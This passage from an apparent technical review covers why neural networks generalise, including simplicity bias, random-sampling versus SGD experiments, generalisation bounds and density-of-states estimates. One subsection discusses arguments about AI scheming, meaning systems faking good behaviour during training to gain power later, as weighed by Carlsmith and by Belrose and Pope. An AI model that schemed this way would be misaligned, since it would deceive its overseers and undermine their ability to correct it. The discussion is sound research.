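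Not every architecture has this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network and measured how quickly each network's output varied across a regular grid of inputs. Random ReLU networks almost always gave smooth, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, lowered complexity, as did layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Multiplying internal values with one another, as transformers do in their attention layers, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect.

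Teney and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave the model random weights and used it to generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were relatively compressible, more so with ReLU activations and less so with tanh or sine.

They also built a network whose random weights favour no frequency over any other. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was useless in practice, although gradient descent could train it. When they repeated the guess-and-check experiments of Chiang and colleagues, the results were still good after they changed the loss function, but not after they switched to this unbiased network. This is fairly direct evidence that the architecture, not the loss, made the random solutions generalise.

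A bias towards simplicity can also hurt generalisation. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a task based on modular arithmetic, where the correct label changes rapidly as the inputs change. The networks reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new data. Some networks with other activation functions solved the task once the researchers tuned the scale of the values entering the activation, but others still failed. Matching the complexity of the target therefore helps but isn't enough.

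### How strong the bias must be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions within a single architecture. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven binary inputs, and drew the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is large enough, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Randomly drawn weights then produce more complex functions.

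Networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$ were trained to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. The networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ did much worse on simple target functions, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones.

The networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ generalised badly even though they still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions was about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and random weights produce all levels of complexity about equally often. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ came close to this, as did ReLU networks. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the functions of complexity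 120 are together $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as those of complexity 20. A random draw then nearly always gives a complex function, even though each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar effect on images. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks fitted all of them. Generalisation got worse as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers increased, both of which move the network further into the chaotic regime. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the networks more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank.

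All these networks were trained with SGD, and $\sigma_w$ sets the starting point of training as well as the prior, so some of the damage could come from a bad starting point. Two further results make this less likely to be the main cause. For the binary task, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data, much as in the exhaustive-learning rule. The result predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of $\sigma_w$. For a squared-error loss, they also calculated exactly how random solutions behave in infinitely wide networks, and this closely matched the results of SGD in their small networks.

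### From prior probability to a number of examples

A function's prior probability also gives a limit on how many examples guess and check needs. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove such a limit for tasks with two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that a network with random weights agrees with the correct labels on all inputs, including unseen ones. If

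$$n > \frac{\log(1/p) + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, guess and check returns a network with an error rate below $\varepsilon$ on new data. The logarithms are natural, $p$ must be below one half, and $\delta$ below one fifth.

For the proof, we can imagine drawing all the random networks before seeing any training data. A perfect network fits every training set, so guess and check stops at the first perfect network, if it hasn't stopped already. Reaching one takes about $1/p$ draws on average, so the procedure chooses from a list of roughly $1/p$ networks that doesn't depend on the training data. A network with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The expected number of such networks on the list that fit the training data is therefore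 below about $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$, which is tiny once $\varepsilon n$ is well above $\log(1/p)$. Pakman and colleagues likewise compare the procedure to learning from a finite class of about $1/p$ functions.

Because of the logarithm, even a tiny prior probability can be enough. If only one weight setting in $10^{100}$ gives a perfect network, about 4,900 examples guarantee an error rate below 5% with 99% probability.

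Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the density itself. With 6 in place of 3 in the formula, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, less than a fraction $\delta$ of the solution volume has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more. This result requires only the prior share of perfect networks, whereas the exhaustive-learning rule requires the prior share of networks at every level of accuracy.

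### Small networks inside large ones

Using the bound requires showing that $p$ isn't too small. To do this, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the correct labels, and they count the weight settings with which a wider network, the student, computes the same function. Every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability.

If a teacher with two hidden units labels the data, the student network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units can match it by fixing the 20 incoming weights of two units and the outgoing weights of all 20. That is 40 weights, so $p$ is at least $3^{-40}$, and about 550 examples guarantee an error rate below 10% with 95% probability. For a student with 1,000 hidden units, the same calculation gives about 11,300 examples, while a standard bound that counts all 11,000 weights gives about 121,000.

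In deeper networks, the superfluous units of one layer must not disturb the units of the next layer that copy the teacher. The connections between them therefore have to be zero. For a plain fully connected network with $L$ layers, this gives

$$\log(1/p) \le \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(d_l^{*}\,d_{l-1} + d_l^{*}\right)\log Q,$$

where $d_l$ is the width of the student's layer $l$, $d_l^{*}$ is the width of the teacher's, and $d_0$ is the number of inputs. The student's own number of weights grows with the product of neighbouring widths, $d_l d_{l-1}$. The bound replaces one of these two widths with the teacher's, which makes it much smaller if the teacher is narrow. It improves further if each unit has a scaling weight that multiplies its whole input, because setting that one weight to zero switches the unit off. The cost of a wider student is then only proportional to its width.

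No one knows how narrow a teacher can be for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to account for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reaching a 25% error rate on ImageNet. It would have to label every image correctly with 159,000 weights and about a twentieth of ResNet-50's channels. They point out that training may be unable to find such a small network even if it exists.

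The count of exact copies fails when weights vary continuously, because a weight has probability zero of taking any exact value. Buzaglo and colleagues have a continuous version for networks with one hidden layer, but it requires the training examples to keep a minimum angle from the boundaries at which the teacher's units switch on. Madhow and Wang prove a result for continuous weights at any depth. They assume that a ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ reproduces the target to within a small tolerance, and draw a random solution from networks of width $W$ and depth $D$. The probability that this solution is off by more than the tolerance on a new input is then, with high probability, at most of order

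$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

Their proof "lifts" the small network into a whole region of large ones. If the small network has fewer layers, they first add layers that pass its values along. In each layer of the large network, $w$ units then copy the small network, and the other $W-w$ units stay switched off. The weights fall into three groups:

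- The weights among the copying units may each vary within a narrow interval around the small network's values.
- The weights from the copying units to the others must be close to zero, and the other units need strongly negative biases, so that the ReLU sets their outputs to zero.
- All weights leading out of the switched-off units are free, because they multiply zeros.

If the small network has width 10 and the large one width 1,000, an inner layer of the large network has a million connections, and 990,000 of them are free. Only the other 10,000 and the layer's 1,000 biases have to lie in narrow intervals. The lifts take up a tiny share of parameter space, but the logarithm of that share grows with $wWD$ rather than with the full number of weights, about $W^2D$. The networks that are wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs and still fit $n$ examples take up on average at most $e^{-tn}$ of the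 whole space. With enough examples, the lifts alone take up more space than all of these networks.

The remaining factor $d$ comes from the width of the intervals. In a deep network, the effect of a small change to a weight can grow from layer to layer, so in the worst case the intervals must shrink exponentially with $d$. Madhow and Wang show that some deep networks are much more stable, and the factor is smaller for these networks.

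The result also extends to wrong labels. Suppose an adversary sees the inputs and changes $m$ of the $n$ labels by a bounded amount. A random network that fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, still has an error of order at most $W(wD+m)d/n$. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network's function for each wrong label, which reproduces that label without changing the outputs on the other training examples, and then lifts the combined network. The theorem requires some extra width for the spikes, a wide enough range of weights, and inputs that don't cluster too closely in their first coordinate.

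The guarantee is weak when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, because the term $Wm/n$ then doesn't shrink with more data. With 1% of labels wrong, the term reaches 1 at a width of only 100, which makes the guarantee trivial because an error probability can't exceed 1.

### When width hurts and depth helps

In some cases most solutions generalise badly. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers, the target matrix, from $n$ measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit them. The model multiplies $d$ weight matrices together, with an optional activation function between them:

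$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots).$$

Here $d$ is the depth, and the size $k$ of the inner matrices is the width.

The target has low rank, which means its rows are combinations of only a few basic rows. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank one, because the second row is three times the first. Anyone who knows the rank is one can work out the 6 from the other three numbers, but without that knowledge it could be anything. Generalisation here means correctly recovering the parts of the matrix that the measurements do not determine.

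Alexander and colleagues prove two theorems about guess and check, with different conditions:

| | Width grows, depth fixed | Depth grows, width fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Antisymmetric, such as linear, tanh or sine | Linear |
| Weight prior | Independent weights, symmetric around zero and scaled to the width, such as Gaussian or uniform | Gaussian, rescaled so that the product of the matrices has size one |
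| Target | Low rank | Rank one and size one |
| Measurements | No special condition | Must roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less |
| Result | Falls to the level of a random draw that ignores the data | Chance of a poor solution falls as one over the depth |

With linear activation and depth two, each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ random terms. As $k$ grows, the entries behave more like independent Gaussian numbers, and something similar happens with the other activations and depths that the theorem covers. In a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers of equal spread, the measured part is independent of the unmeasured part, so conditioning on a good fit gives no information about the rest of the matrix. For Gaussian weights, the difference between guess-and-check and a blind draw shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

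Depth has the opposite effect. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply over the layers. If one direction is stretched twice as much as the next at every layer, it is stretched over a thousand times as much after ten layers. The product of many random matrices is therefore close to rank one. Two rank-one matrices differ by a matrix of rank at most two, and the condition on the measurements ensures that such a difference changes the measurements. A matrix close to rank one that fits the measurements must then be close to the target.

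Alexander and colleagues rely on an existing theorem for gradient descent. It shows that with linear activation, depth two and suitable measurements, gradient descent from small random weights comes close to the target, with a probability that rises towards one as width grows. Together with the theorem on width, this proves that gradient descent generalises in some cases where guess and check doesn't.

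They also ran experiments on 5-by-5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, using linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations (Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero). Guess and check generalised better as depth increased but worse as width increased, falling to the level of a blind draw. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with Leaky ReLU.

### How the results fit together

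The bounds for small networks inside large ones are consistent with the theorem on width. Both bounds grow with the width of the large network, so if the number of examples stays fixed, they eventually allow an error of 100% and guarantee nothing. Alexander and colleagues study this case. Their number of measurements can't grow with the width, because 25 independent measurements completely determine a 5-by-5 matrix. Madhow and Wang's guarantee holds as the network gets wider only if the number of examples grows at least in proportion to $W$.

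The bounds also get worse with depth, whereas the random solutions of Alexander and colleagues improved. Both can be true because the bounds count only the solutions that contain a copy of one small network, and other good solutions may take up much more volume. The theorem on depth, however, relies on a target that matches the prior. Random deep products are close to rank one, which helps when the target has rank one, but the theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank. In the chaotic tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, more layers made generalisation worse.

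The theorem on width may not extend to ordinary classifiers. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs don't overlap, and with an antisymmetric activation, a very wide random network's outputs for them are independent. Two photographs of ships, by contrast, overlap, so their outputs remain correlated at any width, and fitting one gives information about the other. This is consistent with the results of Mingard and colleagues, who found that random solutions of infinitely wide networks generalised on simple targets. The theorem also keeps the training-loss threshold for a fit constant as width grows, and Alexander and colleagues don't rule out that a strict enough threshold at each width would restore good generalisation. Guess-and-check experiments on small image classifiers have given conflicting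 results about the effect of width.

### Counting arguments about scheming

The difference between counting functions and measuring their volume in parameter space also matters in a dispute about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, and finds that much of the case for expecting this rests on a counting argument. Many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while the goals of a system that doesn't scheme are more restricted, so most systems that do well in training might be schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument, and one critic of their essay agreed that treating all goals as equally likely is a poor model. The same way of counting would predict that trained networks almost never generalise, since most functions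 that fit a training set do badly on new data. It would be better to compare how much of parameter space produces each kind of system. Schemers could then be rare even if they have more possible goals, just as the two-unit functions in the 81-setting example outnumber the others but take up only 15% of the weight settings. Schemers could also be common, if the weights that produce them take up more volume. The measurements and theorems above concern labels and matrices, not goals, so we can't use them to determine which is the case.

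## Experiments that draw weights at random until they fit

The theorems about random solutions rely on assumptions about the target or on simplified models. Experimenters can avoid both by running guess and check on real images. Once they have a few hundred or a few thousand solutions, they compare their average test accuracy with that of networks trained with SGD on the same images.

Guess and check draws a fair random sample of all solutions under the prior. Statisticians call this posterior sampling, and Buzaglo and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. SGD isn't guaranteed to sample solutions this way, so a large gap in average accuracy between its networks and those from guess and check would point to a bias in training.

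In classification, a network usually counts as fitting the data if it labels every training example correctly. Regression experiments allow a small error instead. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) counted a network as a solution if its mean squared error was at most 0.01.

### The cost of guessing

The number of draws needed to find a solution also shows how much of the prior the solutions take up. If 2,000 out of 200 million random networks fit, the solutions make up about one part in 100,000 of the prior.

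If randomly drawn weights fit $n$ two-class examples as often as coin flips would, about one draw in $2^n$ fits, and collecting 2,000 solutions would take about 131 million draws for 16 examples and 8.6 trillion for 32. More classes would require more draws, since the probability of guessing 16 labels correctly from ten classes is one in $10^{16}$.

A random network tends to give similar images, such as two handwritten zeros, the same label, so whole groups of images come out right or wrong together. This can make fitting more likely than if each label were an independent coin flip. On the easy task of telling 0 from 7, Peleg and Hein collected random solutions for as many as 128 images, where coin flips would have needed about $3 \times 10^{38}$ draws for a single solution. But some random networks give nearly every image the same label, and a network that does so for all images can't fit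 a training set with two classes. With very few examples, fitting can therefore be even less likely than with coin flips. The number of draws needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples, and most of the experiments stop at 32 examples or fewer.

### The original comparison

Chiang and colleagues used a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit such a training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images. However, the randomly drawn networks that fit the training set did much better on test images than linear models, and about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

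This result depends on comparing random networks with SGD networks only within the same bin of normalised loss, which is the training loss after rescaling each layer. In a talk on the paper, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the solutions that guess and check finds have a higher loss.

The density of generalising solutions concerns all the solutions that guess and check returns, so the relevant comparison is the one without bins. The comparison within bins tests a narrower claim, that SGD generalises well because it reaches a low normalised loss and that most other solutions with the same loss would generalise equally well. Even if this is true, SGD still has an important role, because solutions with such a low loss are uncommon in the random sample.

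Chiang and colleagues also found that accuracy within a bin rose as they made the networks wider. They took this as a sign that widening a network increases the relative volume of good solutions.

### Searches without gradients

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two searches that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time. Random greedy search tries random points near the best network found so far. Both reached test accuracy similar to SGD's.

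*RSO* (Tripathi and Singh, 2020) trained networks on full datasets with an earlier method of this kind. It started from a standard random initialisation and went through the weights one by one. For each weight, it drew a random change and then added it, subtracted it or left the weight as it was, whichever gave the lowest loss on 5,000 random training images. This reached 99.12% test accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.27% for SGD, and 81.80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.94% for SGD.

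These results show that training can find good solutions without computing gradients, but they don't measure density. A search that keeps only changes that lower the loss follows a path downhill, much as SGD does, and such a path can lead to rare solutions. When Tripathi and Singh changed all the weights at once instead of one at a time, accuracy on MNIST was only 94.49% after 600,000 steps, and the search did not make a promising start on CIFAR-10. The volume of good solutions doesn't depend on how many weights are changed at a time, so the difference came from the search.

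The two-weight model from the first section shows the same thing. From (0, 0), gradient descent reaches the generalising solution (1, 1), but a search that adjusts only the first weight until the model fits ends at (2, 0), where the model predicts 2 for the new input instead of the correct 0. The share of solutions that generalise has no effect on either outcome. Chiang and colleagues say that their experiments with larger training sets don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

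### Why SGD stopped early

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiments and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They took eight images of 0 and eight of 7 from MNIST, and used each method to collect 2,000 LeNets that labelled all 16 correctly. They tested them on all 2,008 test images of the two digits. With starting weights uniform between −1 and 1, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. They then switched to Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's random weights to its number of incoming connections. SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

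To see why, let $g(x)$ be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the wrong class. The label is correct when $g(x)$ is positive, and the cross-entropy loss for the image is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-g(x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as $g(x)$ grows, at a rate of $1/(1+e^{g(x)})$. Once $g(x)$ is large, this rate is close to zero, so SGD barely moves the weights.

LeNet has five layers of weights. If we ignore the biases, multiplying all the weights by 5 multiplies $g(x)$ by $5^5$, or 3,125. Suppose an image is only just on the correct side, with $g(x) = 0.01$. Its loss is about 0.69, and SGD still has a large gradient to follow. After we multiply the weights by 5, $g(x)$ is about 31 and the loss is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so the gradient almost vanishes even though the label is no more robust than before.

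Rescaling doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying both outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. Peleg and Hein also found that with weights drawn between −1 and 1, the gradients became tiny early in training. The original comparison was therefore between random solutions and networks that had effectively stopped training as soon as they fitted the data.

Stopping early doesn't remove all of SGD's advantage, however. With Kaiming initialisation, networks trained for just one epoch had about the same range of normalised losses as the random solutions, but were still more accurate on average, even within the same loss bin. Kaiming initialisation also helped SGD on other pairs of classes, including 3 and 5 from MNIST and deer and trucks from CIFAR-10.

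### Two ways to normalise the loss

Any comparison within bins needs a way to remove the effect of scale, and the two groups disagree about how to do this. Chiang and colleagues divide the output by the product of the sizes of the layers, while Peleg and Hein divide it by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the image:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\prod_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert_F}, \qquad \tilde{\rho}(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_{z}\lVert\nabla_x g(z)\rVert_2}.$$

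Here $W_l$ is the table of weights in layer $l$, and $\lVert W_l\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The maximum in the second formula runs over all training and test images $z$.

The second formula estimates the geometric margin, which is how far an image must move before the network changes its label. If $g(x)$ is 3 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the image must move at least 3 units. The maximum slope of $g$ over all possible images is hard to compute, so Peleg and Hein's value is an estimate and may overstate the margin.

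The first formula can be misleading when networks differ in width. A layer that passes on every number unchanged never enlarges the difference between two inputs, whatever its width. But its size $\lVert W_l\rVert_F$ is 2 if it handles four numbers and 4 if it handles 16. With three such layers, the wider network's normalised output is one eighth as large, although the wider layers don't make it more sensitive to its input. The wider network may then need a larger geometric margin to fall in the same loss bin, and networks with larger margins tend to generalise better.

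The choice of formula reverses the finding about width. With the first formula, Peleg and Hein confirmed that random solutions in a fixed bin became more accurate as width increased, but with the second, the solutions became less accurate. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all the solutions, which requires no normalisation.

### Wider and deeper networks

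Peleg and Hein varied the width of LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746 on MNIST, and from 409 to 61,326 on CIFAR-10. To vary depth, they started with a LeNet one third as wide as the original and repeatedly removed its largest layer. On MNIST this reduced the network from five layers with 4,753 weights to two layers with 198. They also tested a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each training set size, they collected 100 solutions with each method, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

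| Change | Test accuracy with SGD | Test accuracy with guess and check | Chance that a random network fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Rises | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
| Deeper network | Stays the same or falls | Falls | Falls |

The main exception was LeNet on CIFAR-10, where guess and check improved slightly up to a third of the original width and then levelled off.

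Peleg and Hein attribute an effect to the architecture if it appears similarly with SGD and random sampling, and to the optimiser if it appears only with SGD. By this test, the benefit of width comes from SGD. Widening the networks made the geometric margins of SGD solutions much larger, but those of random solutions only slightly larger. Width may therefore help training reach good solutions without making them more common.

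The harm from depth appears to come from the architecture and not mainly from the added weights, because widening the networks added far more weights without making the random solutions worse. Deeper random networks were less likely to fit the data, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that they produce more complex functions. SGD could make up for this on easy tasks, such as telling 0 from 7. On harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5 or separating pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its accuracy also fell with depth.

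These trends differ from the theorems on matrix factorisation, where random solutions got worse with width and better with depth, but those theorems concern a simpler model and very large widths or depths. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They expect deeper networks to do well under guess and check with enough data, but sampling takes too much computation for them to test this.

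### Starting SGD from random solutions

To test whether SGD does better only because its usual starting points lie near good solutions, Peleg and Hein started it from 500 networks that guess and check had already found for the 16 images of 0 and 7. These networks had no training errors, but their loss was still above zero, so SGD could keep changing their weights. Nearly all improved, and their mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Afterwards, their accuracies and normalised losses looked much like those of networks that SGD had trained from an ordinary random start.

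SGD thus moved from typical solutions to better ones while still minimising the same loss on the same 16 images. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions it finds take up only a small share of the volume of solutions. They don't measure that share, and it would be hard to measure by sampling, because a sample of 2,000 random solutions will usually contain none of a kind that makes up one in a million.

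The random solutions still did much better than guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy on this task. They averaged 82.8% with only 16 training images, so the architecture and the prior already favour functions that generalise to some extent. SGD reduces the error from 17.2% to 3.7%. The density of generalising solutions may be high if 75% accuracy counts as generalising, but it appears to be low if the threshold is 95%. The experiment therefore contradicts the strong version of the volume hypothesis, in which a random solution does as well as a trained one, at least for training sets of this size.

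The gap may not be as large with more data. By the exhaustive-learning rule, random solutions improve as the training set grows, so with 16 or 32 training images, most of them may still be mediocre.

Peleg and Hein's experiments with 128 images only partly address this. The effects of width and depth remained the same, but telling 0s from 7s is an easy task, and guess and check could not fit that many images on hard tasks. Pakman and colleagues used a different method to study training sets of up to 600 images in ten classes, and found that SGD's advantage over random solutions generally shrank as the training set grew.

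## Estimating the density of solutions for larger training sets

Guess and check would take too many attempts for training sets of several hundred images. With 600 images in ten classes, random labels would all be right only about once in $10^{600}$ attempts. For training sets of this size, researchers have used a method from statistical physics that moves step by step from one network to the next and corrects for how rare each kind of network is.

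### The Wang-Landau algorithm

In 2001, Wang and Landau introduced an algorithm that estimates how many arrangements of a physical system have each level of energy. Pakman and colleagues use it to estimate how many settings of a neural network's weights have each level of accuracy. Each weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ possible settings. The density of states $g(A, Q)$ is the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. A typical solution has the test accuracy $Q$ at which $g(100\%, Q)$ is largest.

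Even a toy network has too many weight settings to check them all. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate that checking every setting of 100 binary weights would take more than $10^{13}$ years at one setting per nanosecond.

A random walk that repeatedly flips a few weights and accepts every flip doesn't help much either. It visits each combination of accuracies in proportion to its count, so it almost never sees a network that fits. If we already knew $g$, we could cancel this effect by accepting a move from $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$ only with probability

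$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

The walk would then always accept a move to a rarer combination, but would accept a move to one that is a thousand times more common only once in a thousand tries. In the long run it would visit all combinations equally often. Since $g$ is the unknown, the algorithm builds up an estimate of it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 and the number of visits to 0 for every combination. Choose a factor $f$ above 1, usually $e \approx 2.718$.
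2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, calculate the new accuracies, and accept or reject the move by the rule above.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by $f$ and add one to its visits. This penalises the combination, because later moves into it become less likely.
4. When the visits are nearly equal, for instance when the lowest number is at least 80% of the average, set them back to 0 and replace $f$ with its square root.
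5. Repeat from step 2 until $f$ is so close to 1 that further visits hardly change the estimates.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 networks have one combination of accuracies and 100 have another, and that each proposed move picks one of the 1,000 at random. At first the walk accepts every move and spends 90% of its time in the large group, so the estimate for that group grows faster. Once that estimate is nine times the other, the walk leaves the large group in 10% of its steps from there. In the small group, 90% of proposed moves lead to the large group, but the walk accepts only one in nine of these, so it also leaves the small group in 10% of its steps from there. The walk now spends half its time in each group, and the ratio of the estimates is the true ratio of 9 to 1.

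The algorithm gives only ratios between counts, which are enough to estimate the density of generalising solutions among all solutions. Mele and colleagues could also calculate the absolute counts, because their walk covered every possible training error and the counts had to add up to $2^N$. However, they recorded only training error, so their results don't show how solutions generalise.

One walker can take a very long time to cross a wide range of accuracies. Pakman and colleagues therefore divide the range into overlapping windows and put a walker in each. In one case, four walkers shared the test accuracies between 62% and 72%. Each had a window about four points wide, half of which it shared with the next walker. From time to time, two neighbouring walkers may exchange their networks. If the first holds network $x$ and the second holds $y$, both in the overlap, and their current estimates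 are $g_1$ and $g_2$, the standard rule accepts the exchange with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_1(x)\,g_2(y)}{g_1(y)\,g_2(x)}\right).$$

Exchanges help a walker stuck among similar networks. At the end, the researchers shift the logarithms of the separate estimates until they match in the overlaps, then join them into one curve.

### Typical low-loss networks compared with trained ones

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the algorithm to networks with continuous weights on a toy problem, separating two noisy spirals with 20 training points on each. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and between 116 and 258 weights in total. Zhang limited every weight to between $-2/\sqrt{W}$ and $2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the number of units per layer.

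For each level of training loss, Zhang averaged the test accuracy of all networks at that level, weighted by volume. Zhang also trained 100 networks of each shape with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. At the training loss these networks reached, the weighted average was 83–87%, while the trained networks scored 71–78%. So on this problem, a typical network had higher test accuracy than a trained one with the same training loss. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap from 11–12 percentage points to 9–11.

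Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the method to networks with up to a million weights. They treat each weight as a particle that moves along a line, and simulate the particles' motion as physicists do for molecules. The current estimate of the density acts as an energy that pushes the particles. If the estimate depends only on the training loss $L$, the force on the weights $w$ is

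$$F = -\nabla_w \log g(L(w)) = -\frac{d\log g}{dL}\,\nabla_w L.$$

At low loss, $g$ rises steeply with $L$, because far more networks have a slightly higher loss. The force therefore points towards lower loss, as in gradient descent, and counteracts the drift of random motion towards higher loss, where the volume is larger. The method uses the gradient to visit rare networks but, unlike an ordinary gradient search, also measures how rare they are.

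Yang and colleagues tested networks on arithmetic problems, real-world tabular data, image recognition and language modelling, measuring generalisation by test accuracy or test loss, depending on the task. Typical low-loss networks generally generalised better than those that SGD and other standard optimisers reached. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of volume, so the group called this the high-entropy advantage. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), presents the result as a volume-based explanation of generalisation. Members of the group found an even larger advantage in grokking, where a network generalises only long after it has fitted the training data.

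The advantage was weaker in wide networks. It disappeared at a width of 1,000, where the comparison was with Adam.

These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments, in which SGD was clearly better than random solutions, because the two groups use different criteria for the networks they compare. Peleg and Hein accept every network that labels the training data correctly, however narrowly. Zhang and Yang's group mostly compare networks at the same low loss, with a limit on the size of each weight. To reach a very low loss with small weights, a network must separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights, and such networks tend to generalise better. An optimiser without this limit can also lower the loss by making the weights larger.

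### Binary networks trained on up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues propose a different explanation, that SGD's advantage depends on the size of the training set. Peleg and Hein mostly used 32 or fewer images, whereas Yang and colleagues used much larger sets. To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues took 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

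The experiments used three architectures. The base network has a convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units, with 75,958 weights. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights. The wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. Each walker flipped three to nine weights at a time. The slowest run took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous number behind each weight, uses only that number's sign to calculate the network's output, and adjusts the number by gradient steps. They used Adam for these steps, with the whole training set for each step in "gradient descent" and a small batch in "SGD". The table shows test accuracy for the base network. The last column is the error rate of the typical random solution divided by that of gradient descent.

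| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

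Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. Measured in percentage points, it does shrink for the base network on both datasets. But this gap tends to shrink whenever both methods approach 100% accuracy. If one method's error falls from 40% to 20% and the other's from 20% to 10%, the gap halves even though the first method still makes twice as many mistakes as the second.

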